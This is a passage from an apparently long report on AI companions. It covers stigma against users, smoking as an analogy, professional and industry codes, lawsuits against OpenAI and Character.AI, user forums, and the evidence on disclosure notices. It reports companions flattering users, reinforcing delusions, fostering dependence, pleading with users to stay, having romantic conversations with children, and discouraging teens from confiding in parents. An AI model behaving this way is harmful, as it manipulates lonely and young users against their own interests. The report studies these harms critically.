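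For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adult users recruited on Reddit. One had posted a screenshot of a chat with an AI companion and deleted it within two hours, after strangers wrote things like "you are psychotic, you need to see a therapist". This user had also received death and rape threats, and knew a woman who got harassing letters by mail. Another participant, a therapist, belonged to a support group whose members responded with the phrase "double-crazy".

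Most of the secrecy in the interviews is more ordinary. One of the 13 participants in *Large Language Lovers* told their adult children that they used AI for business, explaining that "for me it isn't a problem, but for them, it might be". Among the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 20-year-old man with many artist friends who oppose AI tells them he doesn't use it. "I hate living a lie," he said. Shame once made him leave his companion, but he was lonely without it and went back. Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, for various reasons, and five of those seven returned.

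Some users doubt themselves without being criticized by others. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* draws on interviews with 25 users recruited on Chinese social media, whose average age was 26. One wondered "why I'm chatting with GPT when I clearly have friends". Others couldn't decide whether it was wrong to have a human partner and an AI partner at once. Such self-doubt can restrain people even when nobody is watching, but not reliably. A 21-year-old woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said of her attachment, "I know it's bad. I feel a lot of guilt." She was trying to break away from the companion but was still using it.

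Eom and colleagues think that stigma keeps users from talking openly with people who might help them judge what the companion is doing to them, which leaves them more dependent on the app and on other users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* similarly suggests that users who reveal a companion and meet with stigma may reach out to people less. Both are plausible readings of interviews, but neither team measured the effect.

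These studies can't show how many people stigma kept away, because the researchers interviewed only people who had used companions. The transcripts would look much the same even if disapproval had put off nine in ten potential users. The most secretive users are probably missing too, since they are unlikely to volunteer for an interview. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would be to tell a random half of a large group how many of their peers disapprove of AI companions, then track everyone's use and how openly they talk about it.

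The chance of discovery may also change with the technology. Users in *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of companions with visible virtual bodies, worried that these would expose them even if nobody heard the conversation. One said that friends "already freaked out on the voice". Another feared looking like someone who couldn't get on with people, and added, "I don't even like to tell people that I talk to AIs." A visible companion would make a norm easier to enforce, but these users may leave it at home.

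### How harshly people judge AI users

Users' fears seem to be well founded, although most of the experiments concern AI at work or in messages, not companionship.

The largest set, by Reif and colleagues, was four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, according to the abstract reproduced in Bownds (2025). PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes one in which 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and rated those who used AI as lazier and less competent than the others. In another experiment, people expected such judgement and said they would be less likely to tell others that they used AI.

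*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants thought worse of people for handing tasks to AI, especially personal tasks such as writing messages. This disapproval may not extend to people who chat with AI companions, because they aren't passing anything off as their own effort, as a groom does when he has AI write his wedding vows.

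Dang and Liu's *Extended AI Aversion* found something closer to full stigma. People see those who seek advice from AI as less human, particularly in their capacity for emotion. In one scenario, the person was only a manager who used an algorithm to assess job applicants' video interviews. People would probably judge a man with an AI girlfriend more harshly, but this is a guess.

However, people can only judge AI use they know about. University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports experiments by Zhu and Molnar in which people judged senders harshly when they knew AI had written the message. When nobody told them, they assumed a human had written it and thought well of the sender. In the model's terms, the penalty from judgement is high and the chance of discovery is low, so people benefit from hiding their AI use.

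The evidence on AI companions themselves is thinner. In *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, Shekhar and Mabaso (2026) analysed 8,757 YouTube comments on an Australian television report about people in love with AI. Some commenters called the users delusional or creepy. Others sympathised, or blamed lonely modern lives. Shekhar and Mabaso stress that people who comment on one video don't represent the public. Still, a worried user is likely to read their comments. A 21-year-old in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* began to question herself after reading comments, under videos that mocked people like her, saying that such people use AI because nobody loves them.

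In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), users said their companions were good for their social lives, while non-users expected such relationships to be harmful. Either group could be wrong, since users have a reason to defend their choice and non-users are judging something they haven't tried.

Goh, Yap and Hartanto (2026), in *Understanding AI Stigma*, developed a 12-item questionnaire to measure how far people stigmatise AI users. They tested it in five studies with 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. It works the same way in both countries and for both sexes, so researchers can compare scores across these groups. The scores correlated with technophobia and with anxiety about AI. If people look down on AI users partly because the technology frightens them, their disapproval will fall on harmless as well as harmful use. The questionnaire covers AI users in general, but a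 version about companion users could show whether people use companions less when those around them disapprove strongly, or just talk about them less.

### Why judgement may make a companion more attractive

The model kept the companion's value fixed at 10 points, but stigma could raise it. In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, chatbot users often described relief at not having to worry about judgement. Someone who expects more judgement from people has more to gain from a listener she thinks won't judge her.

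Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, tested part of this idea. In their first experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. After writing about it, they all heard the same supportive message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half believed it came from an AI. The AI group was less afraid of judgement (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found similar results when the supposed human was a stranger on a support hotline.

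The third experiment was more realistic, and its results were weaker. Each of 448 people described a bad encounter from their own lives and received one reply, either from a person or from an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fear of judgement was again lower with the AI (1.39 against 1.74), but the two groups did not differ in how anxious, stressed or upset they felt. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people who feared judgement less felt better. This is a correlation, because they randomised who gave the support and not how much people feared judgement. They also studied small slights and measured the effects immediately, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has confided in a companion for two years.

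Still, fear of judgement consistently fell when people thought they were talking to a machine. Stigma against AI companions gives users one more thing they can't discuss with friends, so it may push them further towards the companion. Suppose shame makes the user in the model avoid her friends, and the companion's value to her rises from 10 points to 25. Then even a 50% chance of discovery won't make her stop, because her expected loss is only 20 points. Raveendhran and Foulk did not vary how much people disapproved of AI companions, so this feedback loop is a hypothesis, but it fits well with the case of the man who left his companion out of shame and returned because he was lonely.

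### What happened with smoking

Smoking is the best-known case in which disapproval seems to have reduced harmful use. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and around 11% did in 2023. Over the same decades, governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors, and the evidence on cancer became common knowledge, so disapproval explains only part of the decline.

Alamar and Glantz (2006) tried to estimate how much social disapproval reduces smoking by comparing cigarette consumption and attitudes across American states. They calculated that if people in other states found smoking as unacceptable as Californians did, consumption there would fall by about 15%, as much as it would after a tax rise of $1.17 a pack. This estimate may be too high, since it is easier to disapprove of smoking where few people smoke.

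In a New York survey, Stuber and Galea (2009) found that smokers who felt more stigma were more likely to hide their smoking from their doctors. Evans-Polce and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on smokers' self-stigma and found that it strengthened some people's intention to quit, but was also linked to relapse, stress, social withdrawal and resistance to quitting.

Stigma may also delay treatment. Carter-Harris and colleagues (2014) studied 93 people with lung cancer and found that those who felt more stigma had waited longer to see a doctor about their symptoms. The sample was small, and patients had to remember when their symptoms began. For mental health, Clement and colleagues (2015) reviewed 144 studies with about 90,000 participants and found that stigma had a small to moderate deterrent effect on seeking help. Worry about other people finding out was a particularly common reason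 for not seeking it. A companion user in trouble needs the same kind of help, but has to disclose an additional embarrassing fact, the companion use itself.

### Where the comparison fails

Smoking differs from AI companionship in ways that mostly made stigma more effective and less costly:

- Smoke is visible and it smells, so a smoker has trouble hiding the habit from the people he lives and works with. A companion user needs only to turn the phone over.
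- Smoking damages almost everyone who keeps it up, so even crude disapproval hits the right target. The trials of companions found average effects close to zero, with signs of trouble in a minority.
- Non-smokers had a grievance of their own once they knew that second-hand smoke was dangerous. It is harder to explain to a stranger how his AI girlfriend harms you.
- A smoker whom others avoid doesn't get company from the cigarette. A companion user does get something like company from the companion, so isolating her makes it more valuable.

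A little disapproval might still put off a larger share of companion users than it did of smokers, because nicotine is physically addictive and many people use companions only casually. But casual users also have the least to gain from stopping.

This evidence suggests that stigma against users prevents some use, mostly the light and harmless kind, and leads some heavy users to hide their use. The second effect is better documented, partly because researchers can interview people who hide a companion but can't easily find people who avoided one because of stigma. Stigma looks like a poor way to reduce harmful use among adults. Teenagers may be easier to deter, but a 15-year-old who is ashamed of his companion is less likely to tell a parent when it says something frightening.

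### Disapproval of makers

Critics can direct their disapproval at companies instead of users, as the American "truth" campaign against smoking did. Starting in 2000, it told teenagers how cigarette companies had manipulated the public, without sneering at smokers. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared areas where the advertisements ran more and less often, and estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among school students between 1999 and 2002.

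A company can't hide its product the way a user can hide a habit. Disapproval of the company also gives users nothing to hide, and a user may find it easier to tell a friend that she thinks an app has manipulated her than to say that she is pathetic. Some of this disapproval already exists. Shekhar and Mabaso found that many commenters worried about platforms profiting from users' intimate disclosures.

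However, companies can hide some of a companion's behavior. A companion might start pleading with users to stay only after weeks of attachment, so a journalist testing a new account would not see it.

Disapproval of companies that make AI companions can also stigmatize users. Calling a product a trap for lonely people implies that its customers are lonely and have been trapped. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study disliked it when people assumed "that I have a certain pathology and I need to be somehow rescued". Companies under pressure may also pass the disapproval on through their software. Another participant described how ChatGPT's tone changed and a blue badge appeared when a safety system took over the conversation: "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." If users learn that sad messages get colder replies, they may hide their distress from the companion too, and the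 company's crisis protocol would then fail to detect it.

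## Whether professional codes, company policies and user communities work without law

Most people who disapprove of AI companions know little about the people who use them. Psychologists, developers and forum moderators know more, and without waiting for a legislature they can write rules that distinguish between kinds of use. How well those rules work depends largely on whether anyone can punish violations.

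### What the health professions advise

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises developers to keep reminding users that they are talking to AI, nudge them to take breaks, make the bot less humanlike, and limit its memory to avoid the illusion of a continuous relationship. It advises clinicians to ask patients about chatbots and help them set limits. For example, a patient with social anxiety might practise introductions with a bot, as long as she goes on to try them with people.

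The association had published advice on adolescents, whom it defined as people aged 10 to 25, in June 2025. The UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025) describes the advice. The association called for healthy boundaries in simulated relationships and protective default settings, and warned that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity". Psychologists can allow for a fragile 19-year-old or a steady 16-year-old in a way that a law usually can't, because it has to set an age at which its protection stops.

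Doctors' groups give parents somewhat different advice. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *AI Chatbots* (2026) calls AI companions unsafe for children and urges parents to consider restricting or removing them. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* considers it unrealistic to tell families to avoid all chatbots, because search engines, social media and games now include them. It advises paediatricians to ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep, and parents to start with easy questions such as "Can you show me how it works?"

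The two groups disagree less than it seems. The paediatricians are talking about chatbots in general, and they cite Common Sense Media's recommendation that nobody under 18 use companion apps. If the 15-year-old boy in the earlier example followed both groups' advice, he would probably keep the homework chatbot, give up the companion app and talk to a parent about both.

Calm questions from paediatricians also give children less reason to hide their use of AI companions. The American Psychological Association lists concealment as a sign of over-reliance, but this sign is unreliable where companions are stigmatised, because people whose use is harmless hide it too.

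### Binding on clinicians, optional for developers

Therapists may not combine treatment with romance or even friendship, as Clare Huntington notes in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*. A psychologist who starts a romance with a patient can lose her licence. A chatbot can discuss a user's depression and flirt with him in the same conversation, but its developer doesn't belong to a professional body that could discipline it.

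Even for clinicians, the advisories are weaker than the ethics code, because a psychologist is unlikely to face a penalty merely for never asking about chatbots. She also can't advise patients about chatbot use they don't mention. In a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, covered in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 35% had patients using AI as an auxiliary therapist. The true figure is probably higher, since some patients won't have mentioned it.

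In February 2026, the engineering body IEEE (2026) approved a standard for the products themselves, IEEE 7014.1, which covers general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant or other kind of partner. It addresses "emulated empathy", the appearance of caring without any feeling behind it. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the 29 recommendations, which deal with deception, dependency, flattery, children and bots that imitate the dead. According to McStay, who chaired the working group, developers should, among other things, tell new users that the empathy is simulated, repeat this in long sessions, watch for early signs of dependency and steer distressed users towards human help.

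IEEE calls the document a recommended practice, so developers should follow it but don't have to. McStay accepts that a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth", for instance by citing it in codes of practice or procurement rules. The Emotional AI Lab also suggests that courts could use the standard as evidence of what counts as reasonable design, in which case a company that ignored it might have to explain why in court.

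*AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026) presents a plan by the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, an American nonprofit, for an industry code. Companies, psychologists and children's advocates would agree on safeguards for young users, and a third party would hold companies to them. This was still a proposal in May 2026, and joining would be voluntary.

Joining a voluntary code could have legal consequences. American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims, so the authorities can sue a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. This gives such codes some legal force, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

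### When a state turns a professional limit into law

Illinois closed part of the gap in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can still use AI for paperwork but can't let it conduct therapeutic conversations with their clients. The state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000, including on companies outside any profession. Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

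Such laws work best against bots that claim to be clinicians. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that the psychologists' association told federal regulators about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. Pennsylvania has since sued over the app's psychiatrist bots, and Ruttenberg's *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026) urges other states to bring similar cases.

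But Illinois's law probably doesn't cover the 58-year-old woman's ChatGPT persona, because it has never claimed to be a therapist, even if she tells it things she would otherwise tell one. A company can stay outside such a law by selling its product as a friend, as most companion makers already do.

### What companies promise and what testers find

The large developers' rules on minors, romance and dependence differ a good deal. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and requires a parent's permission for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Its version for teenagers has safeguards against sexual, violent and self-harm content, and long sessions trigger reminders to take a break.

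Anthropic's terms allow only adults to use Claude. In 2025 its usage policy prohibited erotic chats, and under its 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, reliance on Claude is acceptable only if the user would endorse it on reflection. Replika is also meant for adults but sells romance as a feature. Character.AI has stopped teenagers from chatting freely with its characters. Meta's internal guidelines allowed its bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children until August 2025, when Reuters asked about the guidelines and reported on them.

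Apple and Google could restrain thousands of apps at once, because they decide what their stores carry, but their rules do little if the stores won't apply them to big developers. In 2025, Google Play's rules barred AI apps made mainly for sexual gratification, and Apple's barred overtly sexual material. That July, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok app a flirtatious animated companion, Ani, who could strip to her underwear. Apple's store listed Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds.

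Testers have often found that products don't behave as company policies suggest. In 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults use Character.AI through accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, they counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups campaign against such products and decided what counted as harmful, and their testers may have pushed the bots harder than most teenagers would, but it is hard to attribute such a high rate to these factors alone.

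*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of 368 prompts, tests whether general-purpose models encourage attachment. A reply counts as reinforcing companionship if, for example, it presents the bot as better than human company or tries to prolong the chat. It counts as maintaining boundaries if it suggests talking to a person or states the bot's professional limits. All four models tested, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, gave many more reinforcing replies than boundary-maintaining ones. Not every reinforcing reply breaks a company's rules, since just agreeing with a lonely user can count as one. The models tested are also now well out of date.

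OpenAI's own results look better, but the company wrote the test and decided what counted as a pass. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 97% of its test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

OpenAI also points out that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could hide serious overuse. If 95 of every 100 teenagers spent five minutes a day and the other five spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

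### Lawsuits, inquiries and the timing of policy changes

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their main claim is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replies that it already has protections for young users that many rival products lack.

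The states are suing under consumer protection law, and Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of lying about safety. States can therefore use a company's assurances against it, even when no law required the company to give them.

The table sets the main policy changes beside the legal and political events of the same period.

| Date | Lawsuits, inquiries and laws | Company changes |
|---|---|---|
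| February–March 2023 | Italy orders Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data | Replika removes erotic role-play, then restores it for existing users |
| October 2024 | Sewell Setzer's mother sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | A second suit against Character.AI, in Texas; psychologists ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate chatbot companies | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
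| Early August 2025 | Illinois announces its AI therapy law | OpenAI introduces break reminders |
| Late August 2025 | A senator opens an inquiry into Meta; Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Meta says it will train its bots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into companions; a Senate hearing follows | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
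| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 (13th); senators introduce the GUARD Act (28th) | OpenAI announces adult content (14th); Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters |
| March 2026 | Private suits continue | OpenAI abandons its "adult mode" |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
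| September–October 2026 | British Columbia and eight American states sue OpenAI; California and New York enact stricter laws | OpenAI points to its existing safeguards |

Legal pressure usually came before companies changed their policies, often by only a few days. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. That statement is better evidence that legal pressure influenced the decision than the timing is.

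The dates alone are weak evidence that companies were responding to legal events, because those events were so frequent. From early August to late October 2025, the longest gap between the events in the table was about four weeks, so a company that acted on a random date would have seemed to be responding to one of them.

A death can also cause both the legal action and the policy change. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), on the FTC's companion inquiry, opens with the death of Adam Raine, which also led his parents to sue OpenAI. The company's managers read the same news, and they might have added parental controls out of shame or concern even if nobody had sued.

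Software also takes time to build, so OpenAI had probably started on some of its September features before the Raine suit, though the suit may have sped them up. OpenAI introduced break reminders about three weeks before the suit, which can't have caused them unless OpenAI expected it. But companies sometimes adopt a limit early to head off a law, so a change that comes before any legal event may still be a response to legal pressure.

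OpenAI's decision to drop its adult mode is the best example of restraint that no law required, but the company was facing lawsuits and had not yet begun to sell the product. It is much harder to find a company that permanently removed a profitable feature from its companions when no lawsuit, regulator or bill threatened it. Replika removed one in 2023 under pressure from Italy, but restored it for existing users within weeks.

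Federal agencies may not add much pressure in the near term. Engle and colleagues do not expect the FTC to begin enforcement soon, while its study continues, and found no sign of activity by the Food and Drug Administration. The main threat comes from state attorneys general and from private plaintiffs, who had filed more than 25 cases by May 2026.

Companies that have to accept limits often want their rivals to accept them too. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims over social media. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI's response to the eight states called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry". Both responses fit the argument that competition makes it hard for one company to restrain itself when its rivals don't.

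### What user communities do

Communities of AI companion users have rules and moderators to enforce them. Reddit's r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 75,000 members. Before *Large Language Lovers* surveyed such forums, three moderators reviewed its questions. The versions for two forums left out some questions about how humanlike companions seem, because of concerns about implying that AI is conscious.

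The communities protect members from ridicule. Participants in the study valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, and many preferred private or invitation-only groups because public forums attract trolls. Volunteer moderators can also do what a company's crisis protocol is supposed to do. *The AI Amplifier Effect* notes that when Replika removed erotic role-play, forum moderators pinned suicide hotlines for distressed members.

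Members also sometimes challenge one another's beliefs. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* described one camp that thinks a companion is "only a machine" and another that suspects there is a little more to it. When forum members who love chatbots themselves insist that chatbots are machines, they might do more to prevent delusion than a warning label would, because they don't despise the relationship.

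However, some of the correction is harsh. Members who raised "emergent behaviour" on Reddit, meaning signs that a companion had developed beyond its programming, were told they were mentally ill and should "go touch grass". The researchers found that the camps were separating as a result. The members most likely to need a sceptical friend may therefore end up in private groups where everyone agrees with them, which is the same effect that stigma has outside the forums.

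User communities can also entrench the use of companions. In the study's survey of 43 people with companions, respondents said they did more to steer their companions' behaviour after joining groups that share knowledge. About a third of the Reddit discussion was about changes to models and how to cope with them. Members learn how to restore a companion's personality after an update or move it to another company's model. Some praised Grok for having relatively few guardrails. In the Chinese-language community that *The AI Amplifier Effect* studied, members share guides to writing prompts and celebrate relationship milestones together.

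If a developer makes its bot less clingy, a forum can help users find a clingier one. Some users run open models on their own computers, where no company policy applies. Online groups devoted to such software, much of it tuned for romance, have had more than 50,000 members.

Reddit also has forums for people trying to quit Character.AI, where members earn approval by staying away from it. Nobody knows whether the average forum makes people more or less dependent, because people who are already deeply attached are more likely to join one, and no study has randomly assigned users to join or not.

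Many users never join a forum. The 15-year-old boy who talks to his companion in bed has no moderator. Even forum members don't seem to think self-regulation is enough. The 20 people Eom and colleagues recruited from such communities limited their own use and put up with the privacy risks, but they complained that companies avoided responsibility. They rejected both prohibition and deregulation. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends involving affected communities in chatbot legislation, and these forums would be an obvious place to start.

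### Whether laws change what people approve of

Laws can also restrain people indirectly, by changing norms. In *Law and Norms* (2023), the economists Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger tested this with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Participants judged how socially appropriate various acts were and could earn money by matching others' answers, which gave them a reason to report the shared standard rather than just their own opinion.

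The researchers compared acts on either side of a legal threshold. Suppose the speed limit is 70 miles per hour. Driving at 71 is barely more dangerous than driving at 70, so if people judge it much more harshly, the law is the likely reason. The experiments showed that laws can change what people think others find acceptable.

California's default limits for children are an hour a session and two hours a day, and parents who have no idea how much is too much might adopt two hours as the standard. Huntington similarly says that regulation "sends a message to parents" about risk, even if it isn't fully effective. But a threshold can also make whatever falls below it seem safe. An hour and fifty minutes a night may start to look reasonable, and a rule that stops at 18 may lead people to think companions are harmless to adults.

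A law can change what people think others believe without changing their own views. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) studied Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive, but their own attitudes had not shifted. That may be enough to change a social norm, since on Bicchieri's account norms depend on what people expect of one another. But a change in perceived opinion would have less effect on someone who uses a companion app because they are lonely.

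Penalties can also weaken a norm. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. A rich developer might similarly treat New York's daily penalties as a business expense, though it would be harder to treat an order to change or withdraw a product that way. Employees who once objected to a feature on moral grounds might also leave the matter to the legal department.

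None of these experiments involved AI companions, and two of them concerned laws or rulings that most people had heard of. Few parents will read California's statute, so if it changes their sense of what is normal, it will probably be because they see their child's app shut down after an hour.

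## Whether telling users they are talking to a machine protects them

Many American laws on AI companions require the app to interrupt its user with a notice that the companion isn't human. Supporters hope these notices will stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, keep them from growing too attached to it, or break up a session that has gone on too long.

A disclosure rule can prevent deception and still fail at the other two, because most companion users already know they are talking to a machine. The 58-year-old woman in the earlier example named her ChatGPT persona herself. Scientific American reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed, its grieving users knew they had not lost a person but said their feelings were real.

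Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, trace this pattern back to ELIZA, a simple 1966 chatbot that people credited with emotions and empathy even when they knew it was a program. Frei and Sparzynski also point out that many disclosure laws don't apply where the use of AI is obvious. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but it leaves out many of the people most attached to a companion.

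The notice's wording might matter. New York's notice must also state that the companion can't feel human emotion, and a North Carolina bill would require an explanation that it is a statistical model that feels neither love nor lust. Someone who knows her companion isn't human may still believe it cares about her, and these notices could correct that belief when "this is an AI" would not.

A three-hour timer misses most long sessions. If the woman chats for an hour each evening, she would see New York's notice only at the start. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, argues that a single warning isn't enough when the apps' design encourages long, frequent and intimate use. That objection is fair, but repeating a fact that users already know may not achieve much either.

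### The argument that reminders could backfire

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their universities published accounts of the argument, in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and an interview by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. It runs roughly as follows:

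1. People who are attached to chatbots generally know that they aren't human, and this doesn't prevent the attachment.
2. People often confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them.
3. Confiding in someone strengthens attachment.
4. So reminders may lead users to confide more and become more attached.
5. Isolated users may also be sad that their only source of support isn't a person, and a reminder brings this to mind.
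6. So the timing of reminders should depend on the user's state and the topic of conversation.

This is an opinion paper, not an experiment. Its first step relies on studies of people in relationships with chatbots, and its third on decades of research into self-disclosure. The fifth comes from recent work on the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI, in which the same chatbot both comforts and saddens its user.

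The fourth step is the weakest, and the first step undermines it. If users already know that the companion is a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. The reminder could still have an effect if it brings the fact to mind just as someone hesitates to share a secret. Frei and Sparzynski mention evidence that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. Hwang and colleagues also link the impression that chatbots don't judge to more disclosure and reliance, but they take this from earlier research and did not test it.

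The fifth step doesn't have this problem, because being reminded of a fact you already know can still hurt. A widower knows that his wife is dead, but he wouldn't want his phone to remind him every three hours. One of the companion users studied by Nguyen and colleagues felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. No notice had prompted the remark, though, so it doesn't show how much sadness a notice would add.

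Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that stressing that a companion can't be reached in this reality could strengthen a suicidal user's wish to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message. One message isn't enough to establish how reminders affect users, but it is a good reason to word them carefully.

### What labels do in experiments

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies to people's emotional situations, labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them.

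Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't remove all the comfort it gives. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard once they knew a message came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which discusses the experiment, people felt equally heard by humans and AI when both were labelled accurately.

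*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to companionship. In it, 334 German students traded answers to eight personal questions with an unseen partner, whose answers a human or an AI had written beforehand. Students who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it afterward, rating their closeness at 3.72 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.17 for those who thought it was human.

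But closeness still grew during the conversation, by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human one. Going by these averages, more than half of the final gap existed before the personal questions began. The label seems to have reduced how close the students felt at first more than it slowed the growth afterwards. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a notice would do after six months.

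*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also found that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot they knew was an AI. In one experiment, participants chatted for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness before and after.

| Partner | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, known to be AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
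| Human | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |

The groups are small, and the second includes only the 37% of people who believed the chatbot's pretence. These people were lonelier than the others at the start, so the comparison is no longer properly random. Still, the results show no sign that people must be fooled for a chatbot to comfort them.

The little evidence available suggests that people confide less rather than more when told they are talking to a machine. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, students used personal and emotional words at the same rate whether their partner was labelled a human or an AI, but they wrote less to the supposed AI (182 words against 198). *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human called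 Sam. They told Sam more, although most suspected that both were bots. But their answers to D12 were more emotional, which fits Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument a little better.

These experiments may not include the people the argument is about. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that most such research assigns people to a human or an AI, whereas companion users chose to talk to an AI. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone with mental health problems. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they dread other people's judgement might well be reassured to be told it is a machine.

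People can also believe a label without it weakening a chatbot's influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages shifted people's views by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it. But the label reduced the shift by only about one point compared with a label saying a human wrote the message, and that difference could easily be chance. Similarly, a user might accept that her companion is a machine and still follow its advice to stay up talking.

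None of these experiments repeated the label over weeks. No known trial has tested repeated reminders or break prompts in a companion app, and Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from becoming attached. Companies could partly answer this question from their own records. OpenAI, for example, could check how often people close ChatGPT when a break reminder appears.

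### Warnings on slot machines

Gambling companies have used pop-up messages for years, and researchers have studied these much more thoroughly than notices telling users they are talking to a machine. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found that the messages changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

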